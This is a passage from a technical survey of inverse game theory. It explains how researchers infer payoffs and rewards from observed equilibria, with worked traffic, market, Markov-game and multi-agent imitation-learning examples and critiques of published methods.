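In traffic, $x^*$ lists the flows on all the roads and $f(x^*)$ lists their travel times. The condition means that no rerouting of drivers could reduce the total travel time if the travel time on each road stayed the same.

The same condition describes a Nash equilibrium when each player chooses from a continuous range and its payoff is concave in its own action. The entries of $f$ are the slopes of the players' payoffs with the sign reversed, $f_i(a) = -\partial u_i / \partial a_i$. If a player's action is strictly inside its permitted range, the slope must be zero. At the edge of the range, the slope can be nonzero, as long as the player would not gain by moving back inside. For example, if a government caps a price at 5 and a firm charges 5, the observer learns only that the firm would not gain by charging slightly less.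 Bertsimas and colleagues note that some influential econometric methods assume that actions are never at the edge of their range.

In 2014 Ioannis Konstantakopoulos, Lillian Ratliff and colleagues described an application to buildings, a game in which office workers voted on how bright the lights should be and earned points towards a lottery by voting for dimmer lights. The researchers treated the votes as a Nash equilibrium and estimated how each worker traded comfort against the chance of winning. A building manager could use such estimates to decide how large the prizes should be.

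### Inverting the inequality

Observed flows are never exactly in equilibrium, so Bertsimas and colleagues look for the function $f$ that brings them closest. They measure the misfit of an observation $\hat x$ by its residual,

$$\varepsilon = \max_{x}\; f(\hat x) \cdot (\hat x - x),$$

where the maximum is over all feasible $x$. Suppose the counters on the two roads record flows of 7 and 3 instead of 6 and 4. Under the true delays, the roads would then take 24 and 21 minutes, for a total of 231 (in thousands of minutes). If everyone could travel in 21 minutes the total would be 210, so the residual is 21.

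Checking every feasible $x$ is impossible when there are infinitely many, but linear programming duality avoids this. Suppose the feasible flows are the non-negative $x$ that satisfy $Ax = b$. The residual is at most ε exactly when there is a vector $y$ such that

$$A^\top y \le f(\hat x), \qquad f(\hat x)\cdot\hat x - b\cdot y \le \varepsilon.$$

For the two roads, $Ax = b$ is $x_1 + x_2 = 10$, and $y$ is a single travel time that cannot exceed the time on either road. The best choice of $y$ is 21 minutes, which again gives $231 - 210 = 21$.

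With observations $\hat x_1, \dots, \hat x_N$ and unknown parameters θ, the inverse problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta,\, y,\, \varepsilon} \|\varepsilon\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_j^\top y_j \le f(\hat x_j;\theta), \quad f(\hat x_j;\theta)\cdot \hat x_j - b_j\cdot y_j \le \varepsilon_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

As before, a normalisation has to rule out the all-zero solution. The problem is convex whenever $f$ is linear in θ, even if $f$ is very nonlinear in the flows. For instance, a delay of $\theta x^4$ keeps the problem convex because $x$ is known. The method never computes an equilibrium, so it also works if the game has several.

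If the shape of the delay function is unknown, Bertsimas and colleagues assume that all roads share one curve $g$:

$$t_a(x_a) = t_a^0\, g(x_a/m_a).$$

Here $t_a^0$ is the travel time on road $a$ when it is empty and $m_a$ is its capacity, both of which engineers can work out from the road's length, lanes and speed limit. The method fits a smooth, non-decreasing curve with small residuals by minimising $\|g\|_{\mathcal H}^2 + \lambda\|\varepsilon\|$. The norm $\|g\|_{\mathcal H}$ is larger for less smooth curves, and the measure of smoothness depends on a chosen function $k$ of two traffic levels, called a kernel. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to fit relative to smoothness.

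The best of the infinitely many possible curves always has the form $g(z) = \sum_j \alpha_j k(z_j, z)$, where the $z_j$ are the observed traffic levels. The method therefore only has to find the weights $\alpha_j$, which is a convex quadratic problem.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested this on a standard model of Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 roads. They simulated traffic using a common formula for travel time, $g(z) = 1 + 0.15z^4$, in which a road at capacity takes 15% longer than an empty one and a road at twice its capacity takes 3.4 times as long. They added errors of up to 10% to the demand and the flows. A cubic curve, which cannot match the true formula exactly, still predicted new flows with an average error of 5.5%, comparable to the errors they added.

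A good fit does not always mean that the estimated curve is right. In another simulation, two firms set prices 250 times, and the researchers knew everything except the firms' demand functions. When they assumed the correct formula for demand, they recovered the demand functions exactly. Without that assumption, many different curves fitted every observation perfectly. A firm sets its price where its marginal revenue is zero, so researchers can infer from its prices where the marginal revenue curve crosses zero, but little about its slope there.

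Bertsimas and colleagues show this uncertainty by calculating the highest and lowest values that any well-fitting curve could take at each point. The range was wide for the firms and narrow for Sioux Falls, probably because the roads shared one curve and carried many different levels of traffic.

### How much time drivers lose in Massachusetts

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) applied the method to measured traffic in eastern Massachusetts. They had average speeds for more than 13,000 road segments for every minute of 2012. They converted the speeds to flows with a standard traffic model and estimated how many people travelled between each pair of places. They then estimated the delay curve from a small interstate highway network with 24 links, and used it for two larger networks with 74 and 258 links.

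In the evening periods of April 2012, the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5 on all three networks. On the 74-link network, it was close to 1 on some days and above 2.2 on others. A ratio of 1.5 means that ideal routing would cut total travel time by a third, though Zhang and colleagues describe the average as a possible efficiency gain of about 50%.

That is a large loss. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks: Efficiency and Optimality Control* (2007), which studied Boston with a fixed delay formula, the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 if delays are linear. Delays that rise more steeply with traffic allow higher values, so 1.5 is possible. It is open to doubt, though, because Zhang and colleagues compared the ideal routing with the observed flows, not with the equilibrium their model predicts, so errors in the flows can look like losses from selfish driving. On the two roads,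 recording flows of 7 and 3 instead of 6 and 4 would raise the estimated loss from 2.5% to 7.6%.

The estimated delay curves are another reason for caution, because they were steeper in rush hours than at other times even though the roads were the same. Off-peak data include little heavy traffic, so the off-peak curves may be wrong at high traffic levels. Zhang and colleagues call all their numerical results estimates and note that the model for converting speeds to flows has limited accuracy.

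The loss also depends on how busy the roads are. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) describes how, in Boston, London and New York, the ratio is 1 in light traffic, goes up and down as traffic grows, and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. Similarly, the two-road example has no loss with up to 2,000 cars an hour, because everyone should take road 1 and does. The loss peaks at 8% with 4,000 cars, then falls to 2.5% with 10,000 and keeps shrinking. An estimate for April evenings is therefore of little use for predicting the loss at other times of day.

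### Choosing among payoffs that fit

When several sets of parameters minimise the residual equally well, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, propose choosing the incenter, the point furthest from violating any of the conditions. They measure this distance as an angle because doubling all the parameters changes nothing.

Suppose drivers pay a \$1 toll to save 5 minutes, but not to save 2. A minute is then worth between 20 and 50 cents to them. If we plot the value of a dollar on one axis and the value of a minute on the other, these limits are two lines from the origin. The incenter is the line that bisects the angle between them, which puts the value of a minute at 34 cents. A small error in either limit would leave this estimate within the permitted range.

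However, the choice depends on the units. If the analyst measures time in hours, the limits become \$12 and \$30 an hour, and the line halfway between them gives \$17.15, or 29 cents a minute. The incenter also cannot choose among the consistent parameters if the conditions are equations, as they are when both roads are in use, because every point in the set is then on its boundary. Cui and colleagues use a version that penalizes violations instead of forbidding them when no parameters fit exactly or there are too many conditions to list.

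They compared their methods with the residual method on simulated price competition between two firms. Their best version had an average parameter error of 0.66, while the best rival's was 0.98. If the parameter vectors have length one, perpendicular vectors would give an error of 1.41, so neither estimate was close to the truth, even though the data contained no noise. Their best version also had the advantage of extra information about how the firms' payoffs respond to prices.

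The traffic test is less informative because Cui and colleagues compared their own methods only with random guesses. They left out the residual method because they considered it intractable with infinitely many constraints. But Bertsimas and colleagues had already used duality to remove those constraints and applied their method to the same Sioux Falls network.

### Counting what players could still gain

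Andreas Feik, Pierre Pinson and Dario Paccagnan address noisy data in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*. As described earlier, their loss is the players' total gain from deviating alone:

$$\ell_{\text{sub}}(\theta) = \sum_i \max_{x_i} \big[u_i(x_i, \hat x_{-i};\theta) - u_i(\hat x;\theta)\big].$$

If the payoffs are linear in θ, so is the gain from any particular deviation. The maximum of linear functions is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions, so the loss is convex. An algorithm can minimise it by computing each player's best response to the observed actions of the others, without solving for an equilibrium.

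Ideally, an analyst would minimise the prediction error $\ell_{\text{pred}}$, the squared distance between the observed actions and the nearest equilibrium under θ. This is usually too hard, because it requires solving for an equilibrium at every trial value of θ. Feik and colleagues show that their loss lies between a multiple of the prediction error and the residual, which they write as $\ell_{\text{VI}}$:

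$$\Big(\mu - \frac{L}{2}\Big)\,\ell_{\text{pred}} \;\le\; \ell_{\text{sub}} \;\le\; \ell_{\text{VI}}.$$

$L$ limits how quickly the slope of a player's payoff can change with its own action, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the slopes of all the payoffs together push the players back towards equilibrium. The upper bound holds because the residual extrapolates each payoff along its tangent line, and a concave payoff lies on or below that line.

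Suppose two firms with no costs can each produce between 0 and 6 units, and the market price is 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium both produce 4, but the recorded outputs are 5 and 4. The squared prediction error is 1. Firm 1 could raise its profit from 15 to 16 by producing 4, and firm 2 could raise its profit from 12 to 12.25 by producing 3.5. The new loss is the sum of these gains, 1.25. The residual is 14 because it is calculated as if each firm's profit would keep rising at the same rate until its output reached zero.

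In this example $\mu$ is 1 and $L$ is 2, so the lower bound is zero and guarantees nothing. The loss is still at least a quarter of the squared prediction error, so the method can work even when the theorem does not apply.

Feik and colleagues tested both methods on simulated networked Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to sell in each of the markets they can reach. The simulation had 20 firms and seven markets, and each method estimated demand and costs from 20 noisy observations. With almost no noise, both methods predicted new equilibria nearly perfectly. Once the noise passed about 5% of the firms' outputs, the residual method's errors rose sharply, while the new method's errors grew gradually. When the noise was high, more data made the residual method worse and the new one better.

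The residual method probably failed because it can fit inconsistent observations by flattening the payoffs. If a firm's profit hardly depends on its output, almost any output is close to optimal, so the fit looks good but the model cannot predict what the firm will do.

This advantage disappears when each player's payoff is linear in its own action, because the two losses are then equal. This is true of Wardrop equilibrium, where one driver's choice does not change the travel times. With recorded flows of 7 and 3, each of the 7,000 drivers on road 1 could save 3 minutes by switching, for a total of 21,000 minutes, which equals the residual. Replacing the residual with the new loss would therefore not have changed the Massachusetts estimates.

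## Recovering rewards in Markov games

Ryan's study of cement makers compared each firm's policy with a limited list of alternatives. Machine-learning researchers usually look for rewards under which no player would do better with any other policy. They do this by turning the game into a separate decision problem for each player.

### One decision problem per player

Suppose the observer knows how the environment changes and what policy $\pi_i$ each player $i$ follows. From player $i$'s point of view, the others are then part of the environment, and averaging over their actions gives

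$$\bar R^i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,R^i(s,a_i,a_{-i}), \qquad \bar P^i(s'\mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

These define an ordinary Markov decision process. The joint policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player's policy is optimal in its own induced process, so the rewards must satisfy

$$V^i(s) \;\ge\; \bar R^i(s,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P^i(s'\mid s,a_i)\,V^i(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a_i.$$

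With the policies fixed, the value $V^i$ of the observed play is linear in the rewards. Each condition is therefore a linear inequality, and the observer can handle one player at a time with methods like those of Ng and Russell.

For example, suppose two hunters play the Stag-Hare game every day with γ = 0.9. After a successful stag hunt, stags are scarce for a day, and each hunter can only catch a hare worth 1. The hunters choose Stag whenever they can. An observer who considered only one day would conclude that Hare is worth at most 3 to a hunter whose partner chooses Stag. But a hunter who chose Hare would leave the herd intact and could choose Hare again the next day. Choosing Hare every day has a discounted total of ten times its daily reward, while alternating between 3 from the stag hunt and 1 the next day has a discounted total of 20.5. The daily reward for Hare can therefore be at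 most 2.05.

As in one-shot games, the conditions depend on $R^i$ only through its average $\bar R^i$ against these particular opponents.

### When the others would respond

The reduction fixes the other players' policies but lets their actions vary with the state, so it accounts for any reaction that depends on the state. It goes wrong if they react to something the state leaves out. Suppose two players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate only as long as the other has never defected, and the observer's model has a single state. In player 1's induced problem, player 2 always cooperates, whatever player 1 does. The observer therefore infers that the reward for defecting against a cooperator is no higher than the reward for cooperating, when it is 5 instead of 3. Adding the history of play to the state corrects the model, but the observer still has no evidence of player 2's retaliation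 because nobody has defected.

Responses also matter when the observer uses the rewards to make predictions. Suppose a driver at a junction gets 5 for going while the other waits, −35 if both go, and 0 for waiting. If the other driver waits 90% of the time, going is worth 1 on average. If a new road layout makes the other driver go half the time, going is worth −15. An observer who knows only the average of 1 can't predict this drop. Even with the full rewards, the observer has to solve the new game, because the first driver will now wait more often and the other may respond by going more often.

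Some methods ignore these links between players. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this with two simulated predators chasing a randomly moving prey on a five-by-five grid. They compared their own method with a version that fitted each predator's rewards as if the other predator did not affect them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed policies was at least a hundred times smaller when the model included the link. However, the test measured only how well the models predicted behaviour, and the linked model had more parameters to fit it with.

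### Which equilibrium the observer assumes

In 2010, Natarajan and colleagues avoided strategic questions by assuming that a central controller coordinates the agents towards a common goal. In 2012, Tummalapalli Sudhamsh Reddy and colleagues dropped the controller and assumed that each agent pursues its own reward and that the agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium. This lets the observer infer each agent's reward separately.

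Xiaomin Lin, Peter Beling and Randy Cogill studied two-player zero-sum games, where a single reward function has to explain both players' policies. Many reward functions still fit, so they put a prior probability on rewards and chose the most probable one that makes the observed policies optimal against each other. They tested this on a simplified game of soccer, using priors that contained different amounts of information. The prior's covariances, which express beliefs about which rewards are likely to be similar, mattered more than its average values. An analyst therefore needs to know which positions on the field resemble one another, but does not need a good guess at the reward for each.

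Outside zero-sum games, the observer also has to specify which solution the players have reached. In a 2019 paper, Lin, Stephen Adams and Beling developed five versions of the inverse problem, each with a different assumption about that solution. The choice matters even in the one-shot Stag-Hare game, where the true payoffs conflict with all five assumptions if both players always choose Hare.

| Assumption about the players | Conflict with the true payoffs |
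|---|---|
| They maximise their total payoff | Hare gives a total of 2, and Stag would give 6 |
| They play the correlated equilibrium with the highest total | Both choosing Stag is a better one |
| They play the Nash equilibrium with the highest total | Both choosing Stag is a better one |
| Each gets the most that the game offers it | Each gets 1 and could get 3 |
| They play an equilibrium in which no player loses if the others change their actions | A player loses 1 if its partner switches to Stag |

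The true payoffs are consistent with assuming only that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, but so are a great many others. Stronger assumptions narrow the set, but they rule out the possibility that two players are stuck in a bad equilibrium.

### Searching for rewards and deviations together

*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* looks for parameters θ of the rewards that leave the players as little as possible to gain by deviating:

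$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \sum_i \Big[V^i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i};\theta) - V^i(\pi;\theta)\Big].$$

Here π is the observed joint policy, $\pi_i'$ is a deviation by player $i$ alone, and $V^i$ is player $i$'s expected value from the start of the game. The minimum is zero if some θ makes π a Nash equilibrium. For one-shot games, this is the loss Feik and colleagues use. The algorithm alternates between changing the deviations to increase the players' gains and changing θ to reduce those gains, then averages θ over all rounds. In the hunters' example, suppose the current θ makes Hare worth 2.5 against a partner who chooses Stag. Choosing Hare every day is then worth 25, which is 4.5 more than the observed play, so the next step lowers the 2.5 reward or raises the rewards from the observed play.

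The guarantee of polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a power of the required accuracy, depends on several conditions:

- The gain from a deviation in each state must be convex in θ, as it is when rewards are weighted sums of known features.
- The permitted values of θ must form a closed, bounded and convex set, and the rewards, transitions and policies must vary smoothly.
- A policy that small changes cannot improve must be close to the best one available. This holds in games with finitely many states and actions.
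- The family of policies the algorithm searches must be rich enough to contain the best responses.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time but can still be slow. The bound on the number of steps grows as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, where ε is the largest gain the observer will accept, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about a thousand. The bound also grows when equilibrium play often visits states in which the game seldom starts.

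The method also needs more access than most observers have. It assumes the players' policies are known and requires a simulator that can play out any joint policy and return the rewards and transition probabilities, with their derivatives. A robotics laboratory may have such a simulator, but someone studying real drivers would first have to build one.

If the observer has only records of play, the algorithm must find the policies as well as θ. It then minimises the players' gains from deviating plus a penalty for differences between simulated and recorded outcomes. This is much harder because it includes finding a Nash equilibrium, so the algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a point that small changes cannot improve.

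The penalty is meant to match outcomes on average, but as written it compares independent random draws, so it can favor a wrong model. If drivers go 80% of the time, a correct model's draws differ from the recorded ones 32% of the time, while a model in which drivers always go differs only 20% of the time and gets a better score. Comparing average outcomes would fix this.

This version produced the forecasts of Spanish electricity prices mentioned earlier. The state consists of the electricity supply and the consumers' budgets. Resellers set prices for today's market and for tomorrow's, and consumers choose how much to buy in each. The data are hourly prices and total demand.

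The model's training and test periods overlap, and it also may not have recovered what consumers want. It assumes that consumers have linear utilities and treat electricity today and tomorrow as substitutes. In the simulated markets described earlier, the algorithm usually failed to recover preferences of this kind, but it succeeded 99.6% of the time when buyers spent a fixed share of their budget on each good. Those shares reveal buyers' tastes directly. A buyer with linear utilities spends only on whatever offers the best value, so its purchases show which good it prefers at current prices but not by how much.

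### Action values first, rewards second

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* replaces Nash equilibrium with quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and restricts the game to two players with opposite rewards, which makes the equilibrium unique. The game lasts a fixed number of steps. At each step $h$, the method first estimates the action value $Q_h(s,a,b)$, which is the value player 1 can expect from step $h$ on if the players choose $a$ and $b$ at that step and play the equilibrium afterwards.

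The action values are weighted sums of known features, $Q_h(s,a,b) = \theta_h \cdot \phi(s,a,b)$. Let player 1 choose $a$ with probability $\mu_h(a\mid s)$ and player 2 choose $b$ with probability $\nu_h(b\mid s)$. The logit formula gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\mu_h(a\mid s)}{\mu_h(a'\mid s)} = \theta_h \cdot \sum_b \nu_h(b\mid s)\,\big[\phi(s,a,b)-\phi(s,a',b)\big],$$

and player 2 supplies similar equations with the sign reversed. The observer needs to know β, puts the observed frequencies into these equations and solves for $\theta_h$ by least squares. With $S$ states and with $m$ and $n$ actions for the two players, there are $S(m+n-2)$ equations at each step. The rank condition is that they contain as many independent equations as there are features. If they do, only one $\theta_h$ fits. If they don't, the method keeps every $\theta_h$ below a chosen size that nearly satisfies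 them.

To get from action values to rewards, the observer subtracts what the players expect from the next step onwards:

$$r_h(s,a,b) = Q_h(s,a,b) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}(s').$$

The observer estimates the transition probabilities $P_h$ from the same record and calculates $V_{h+1}$ from the action values and policies at step $h+1$. The paper states that the reward at step $h$ is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one. But the formula uses only steps $h$ and $h+1$, so the condition at those two steps is enough.

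A more serious problem is that the paper's other assumptions prevent the rank condition from ever holding in a Markov game. One of them is that the transition probabilities are linear in the same features. Because probabilities sum to one, some combination of the features must equal 1 for every state and joint action. Adding that combination to the action values raises them all equally and changes nobody's choices, so it can't be detected from observed play. At best, the equations determine the action values, and hence the rewards, up to a constant at each step. This does not affect predictions of play, but the rewards are not unique in the sense the paper claims.

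The estimated set of rewards approaches the true set at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of recorded games, apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many games therefore halve the error. This requires the players to reach every state at every step with some minimum probability. (Where they don't, the observer can assume that the policies themselves depend on a few features and estimate them by maximum likelihood, pooling data across states.)

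The rate applies to the whole set of rewards that fit, and a single estimate from that set can improve more slowly. In simulations with four states and five actions per player, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* reports that ten times as much data reduced the error in predicted policies from 0.0071 to 0.0024, about the threefold improvement the rate implies, but reduced the error in the rewards only from 2.46 to 1.44. An undetermined constant would produce this pattern, because it shifts the rewards without affecting play.

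### Separating altruism from an agent's own reward

The induced decision problem changes when an agent's partners change, and an observer can use this to find out whether the agent cares about them. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (the September 2025 paper mentioned earlier) models agent $i$'s reward in a group of $n$ as

$$R^i(s,a) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i} r_k(s,a_k).$$

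The intrinsic reward $r_i$ is what the agent wants for itself. The agent's altruism $\lambda_i$ is positive if it wants the others to do well, zero if it is selfish and negative if it wants to harm them. In a one-shot game, $\lambda_i$ would be undetectable because it multiplies a term that depends only on the others' actions. Over many steps, $\lambda_i$ affects behaviour because an agent's action changes the state, and the state affects the rewards the others can get.

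Suppose a cook can put a plate within a colleague's reach. This lowers the cook's reward by 0.2 and raises the colleague's by 1 in the next step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a cook whose altruism (the weight on the colleague's reward) is above 0.22 will do it, but so will a selfish cook who enjoys handing over plates. Pairing the cook with a colleague who gains nothing from the plate separates the two explanations, because only the cook who enjoys handing over plates will still do it.

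The two-group result described earlier assumed that the agents' altruism was known. The paper also proves that observing every agent in two sufficiently different groups can determine each agent's altruism exactly and its intrinsic reward up to a constant. Three agents working in pairs can be enough, since each agent belongs to two of the three possible pairs. The proof assumes that agents know one another's rewards, that each agent is equally altruistic towards all the others, and that they play a quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

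The most accurate of the paper's methods does not assume QRE play. It first infers which policies could have produced the record, then favours rewards under which each policy is close to a noisy best response to the others. In random games with three players and 512 states, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with four groups and 0.352 with one group and the same total amount of data, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. A slower method that assumes QRE play reached 0.059 with one group, so a single group can still give a low error when the behavioural model is right.

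A second experiment used three simulated cooks, who worked in pairs and were slightly hostile to one another. Observing all three pairs instead of one reduced the error in altruism from 0.076 to 0.008 and the error in intrinsic rewards from 0.225 to 0.016. The researchers could then replace one cook with an artificial partner and set its altruism to any level, including levels that none of the cooks had shown. Nobody has yet shown that altruism can be separated from intrinsic rewards as well in people, whose concern for others often depends on who they are dealing with.

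### Very large populations

None of these methods can track a whole city. If a thousand drivers can each be in any of 50 places, there are $50^{1000}$ joint states. Mean-field games, which two groups of mathematicians introduced independently around 2006, replace the other agents with a distribution $m_t$, the share of the population in each state at time $t$. An agent's reward is then $r(s,a,m_t)$. In equilibrium, the policy $\pi_t$ is optimal for an agent who takes the sequence of distributions as given, and everyone following that policy produces the same sequence:

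$$m_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} m_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,m_t).$$

This again reduces the observer's problem to a single decision problem, with $m_t$ in place of the other players' policies. Wardrop equilibrium on a road network is the one-step case.

Inversion now requires that the agents be interchangeable, with the same reward and options, that each be too small to affect the distribution, and that the observer have enough data to estimate $m_t$. If a population contains both commuters and tourists, a method that fits one reward function may return a compromise that describes neither group. An observer can also learn little from a single sequence of distributions about how agents react to crowding, for the same reason that one day's traffic could not determine the delays on two roads.

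In 2018 Jiachen Yang and colleagues inverted a mean-field game by treating the whole population as one decision maker that maximises the average reward. Yang Chen and colleagues showed in 2022 that this is valid only if the agents fully cooperate, and proposed inferring rewards from individual behaviour instead. The two-road example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an observer knows that roads 1 and 2 take 10 and 18 minutes when empty, and that each extra thousand cars adds 1 minute on road 2. The observer sees 6,000 cars on road 1 and 4,000 on road 2. If the observer assumes that each driver minimises their own travel time, they correctly infer that each extra thousand cars adds 2 minutes on road 1. If they assume that the drivers together minimise average travel time, they infer 1.33 minutes, which is a third too low.

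## Learning rewards and policies by adversarial training

Replacing the other agents with a distribution works only if they are interchangeable, which three warehouse robots with different jobs are not. If we divide each robot's two coordinates into 100 steps, their positions alone give $100^6$, or a trillion, joint states, and a few hundred recorded runs will visit hardly any of them twice. The observer therefore needs a function that also works in states missing from the record, usually a neural network that takes positions and velocities as input. The transition probabilities are usually unknown, but the observer may be able to run any actions in a simulator.

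Searching for rewards in a simulator is slow if every trial reward requires training new policies to see how agents would behave under it. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning for single agents in 2016, and *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies* (2020) describes how it avoids this repeated training. "Adversarial" here means that two networks train against each other, and does not refer to the attackers in security games.

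### Training against a discriminator

Adversarial training uses two networks, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrations rather than the policy. The policy's reward is $\log D(s,a)$, which is higher for behaviour that looks like the demonstrations.

Suppose recorded drivers go 80% of the time at a junction, and an untrained policy goes half the time. Given equal numbers of recorded and generated choices, the best discriminator assigns a probability of $0.8/(0.8+0.5)$, or 62%, that a choice to go was recorded, and 29% that a choice to wait was. The rewards are the natural logarithms of these probabilities, −0.49 for going and −1.25 for waiting, so the policy learns to go more often. The discriminator then retrains on the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats until the policy also goes 80% of the time.

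Song and colleagues extended this to Markov games in 2018, in a method known as MA-GAIL. With one discriminator per agent, the objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_i \log D_i(s,a_i)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i \log\big(1-D_i(s,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the experts' joint policy. (The paper swaps the labels, so its $D_i$ is high for generated behaviour.) The policies start from behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning of actions from states. The algorithm then runs all the policies together in the simulator, updates the discriminators, updates each policy by reinforcement learning, and repeats.

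### From a Nash condition to imitation

Song and colleagues start from the Nash equilibrium conditions for a Markov game, extend them over many steps and turn them into penalties, weighting each sequence of states and actions by its probability under a deviation. The penalties then add up to the players' total gain from deviating alone, the quantity that several earlier methods minimise. This leads to the inverse problem

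$$\max_r\ -\psi(r) + \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r_i] - \max_\pi \sum_i \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\,\pi_{E,-i}}[r_i] + c\,H_i(\pi_i)\Big),$$

where $\psi$ penalises some reward functions more than others, and $c\,H_i$ is a bonus for entropy. Under certain assumptions, solving for the rewards and then for an equilibrium gives the same policies as directly matching how often the experts visit each state and take each action. One choice of $\psi$, without the entropy bonus, produces the discriminator objective.

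The method selects the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy and assumes that the recovered rewards have only one such equilibrium. Under the true Stag-Hare payoffs, this is the mixed equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 3/4, even if the experts always chose Stag. The theory also compares each learner with an expert whose partners are the other experts. Only recordings of the experts are available, so the algorithm has to train each learner alongside other learners.

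The observer can build knowledge of the game into the discriminator. If the agents share a reward, one centralised discriminator evaluates their joint behaviour. If the observer knows nothing about how their rewards are related, each agent has its own discriminator.

The zero-sum form relies on the fact that, in equilibrium, expert 1 does at least as well against a learned player 2 as against expert 2, while a learned player 1 does no better against expert 2 than expert 1 does. The discriminator learns a reward that gives expert 1 a high score against the learned player 2 and the learned player 1 a low score against expert 2. In practice, it compares pairings that combine a recorded expert trajectory with a generated one, so the expert's actions never respond to the learned opponent.

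Song and colleagues tested all three forms in particle worlds, simple simulations in which agents move on a plane. In a communication task, a speaker that cannot move must guide a listener to a landmark. Centralised MA-GAIL matched the experts with 200 demonstrations, while behaviour cloning fell well short even with 400. In keep-away, an adversary tries to stop an agent from reaching a target. Against an adversary trained by behaviour cloning, an agent trained the same way scored 24.2, one trained with zero-sum MA-GAIL scored 27.8, and one trained with decentralised MA-GAIL scored 28.7.

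In another test, two-legged walkers carried a plank over bumpy ground after learning from demonstrations on flat ground with heavier loads. Walkers trained by cloning failed 39.8% of the time, compared with 26.2% for those trained by centralised MA-GAIL. MA-GAIL had an advantage because it practised on the bumpy ground, whereas cloning used only the demonstrations.

### Why no reward is left at the end

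Once the policy at the junction goes 80% of the time, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so it gives both actions a probability of 1/2 and both earn a reward of −0.69. Training a new policy on this final reward would not favor going over waiting.

This does not matter to someone who only wants the policies. *MAAIP* (2023), for example, adapts the method to animate characters that imitate recorded fights. But to learn what the agents value, an observer needs a discriminator that still contains a reward when training ends.

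Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended a single-agent solution to this problem. Their method, MA-AIRL, gives the discriminator a fixed form:

$$D_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i) + \pi_i(a_i\mid s)}.$$

The policy's probability $\pi_i$ is known, and only $f_i$ is learned. When the policy matches the record, $D_i$ is again 1/2, which now requires $f_i = \log \pi_i(a_i\mid s)$. At the junction, $f_i$ is −0.22 for going and −1.61 for waiting. The difference of 1.39 is the log odds of going, so in a one-shot game adversarial training recovers the same information as the frequency method for quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

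Over many steps, $f_i$ estimates the advantage of an action, meaning how much more it is worth than the state's value. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the reward still has to be extracted from this. MA-AIRL does so by splitting $f_i$ into two networks:

$$f_i = g_i(s,a_i) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s).$$

The second part, called a shaping term, does not affect equilibrium play. It might add to an agent's reward when the agent approaches a landmark and subtract the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when it moves away. Ideally, $h_i$ captures any such shaping and leaves the reward itself in $g_i$.

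### Players who respond to actual actions

To connect rewards with the probability of joint actions, Yu and colleagues define a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. The players take turns revising their actions. Each looks at what the others are currently doing and chooses with probability

$$P(a_i\mid a_{-i}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\beta\,u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big)}.$$

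After many revisions, the joint actions settle into a stable distribution, which is the equilibrium. In a Markov game, the same process applies at every step, working backward from the last, with action values in place of payoffs.

In the Stag-Hare game at β = 1, both players choose Stag 81% of the time, both choose Hare 11% of the time, and each of the two mismatches occurs 4% of the time. Under ordinary QRE, where players respond only to averages, both would choose Hare 0.4% of the time.

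This distribution usually has no simple formula, so computing the likelihood of the joint actions is intractable. Yu and colleagues replace the likelihood with a pseudolikelihood, the product of each player's probability of acting as it did given the others' actions. They prove that with enough data this gives the same estimate as the likelihood. In the Stag-Hare example, the log odds of Stag are 3 when the partner chose Stag and −1 when the partner chose Hare, so the observer recovers both payoff differences.

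The observer could not do this under QRE, since there is a gain only if the players respond to each other's actions. If they choose independently, as in QRE at β = 1, the log odds of Stag are 2.8 whatever the partner did. An observer using the pseudolikelihood would then infer that Stag is better than Hare by 2.8 even against a partner who chooses Hare, when it is actually worse by 1.

The theory is also less secure in competitive games. If the players share a reward, their choice probabilities are consistent with a single joint distribution. Otherwise they may not be. Yu and colleagues cite work suggesting that the mismatch is small in large datasets, but it is not small in matching pennies. Suppose β is 1 and player 1 wins if the coins match. If player 2 always revises last, the coins differ in 88% of recorded rounds, and the pseudolikelihood implies that player 1 wants them to differ.

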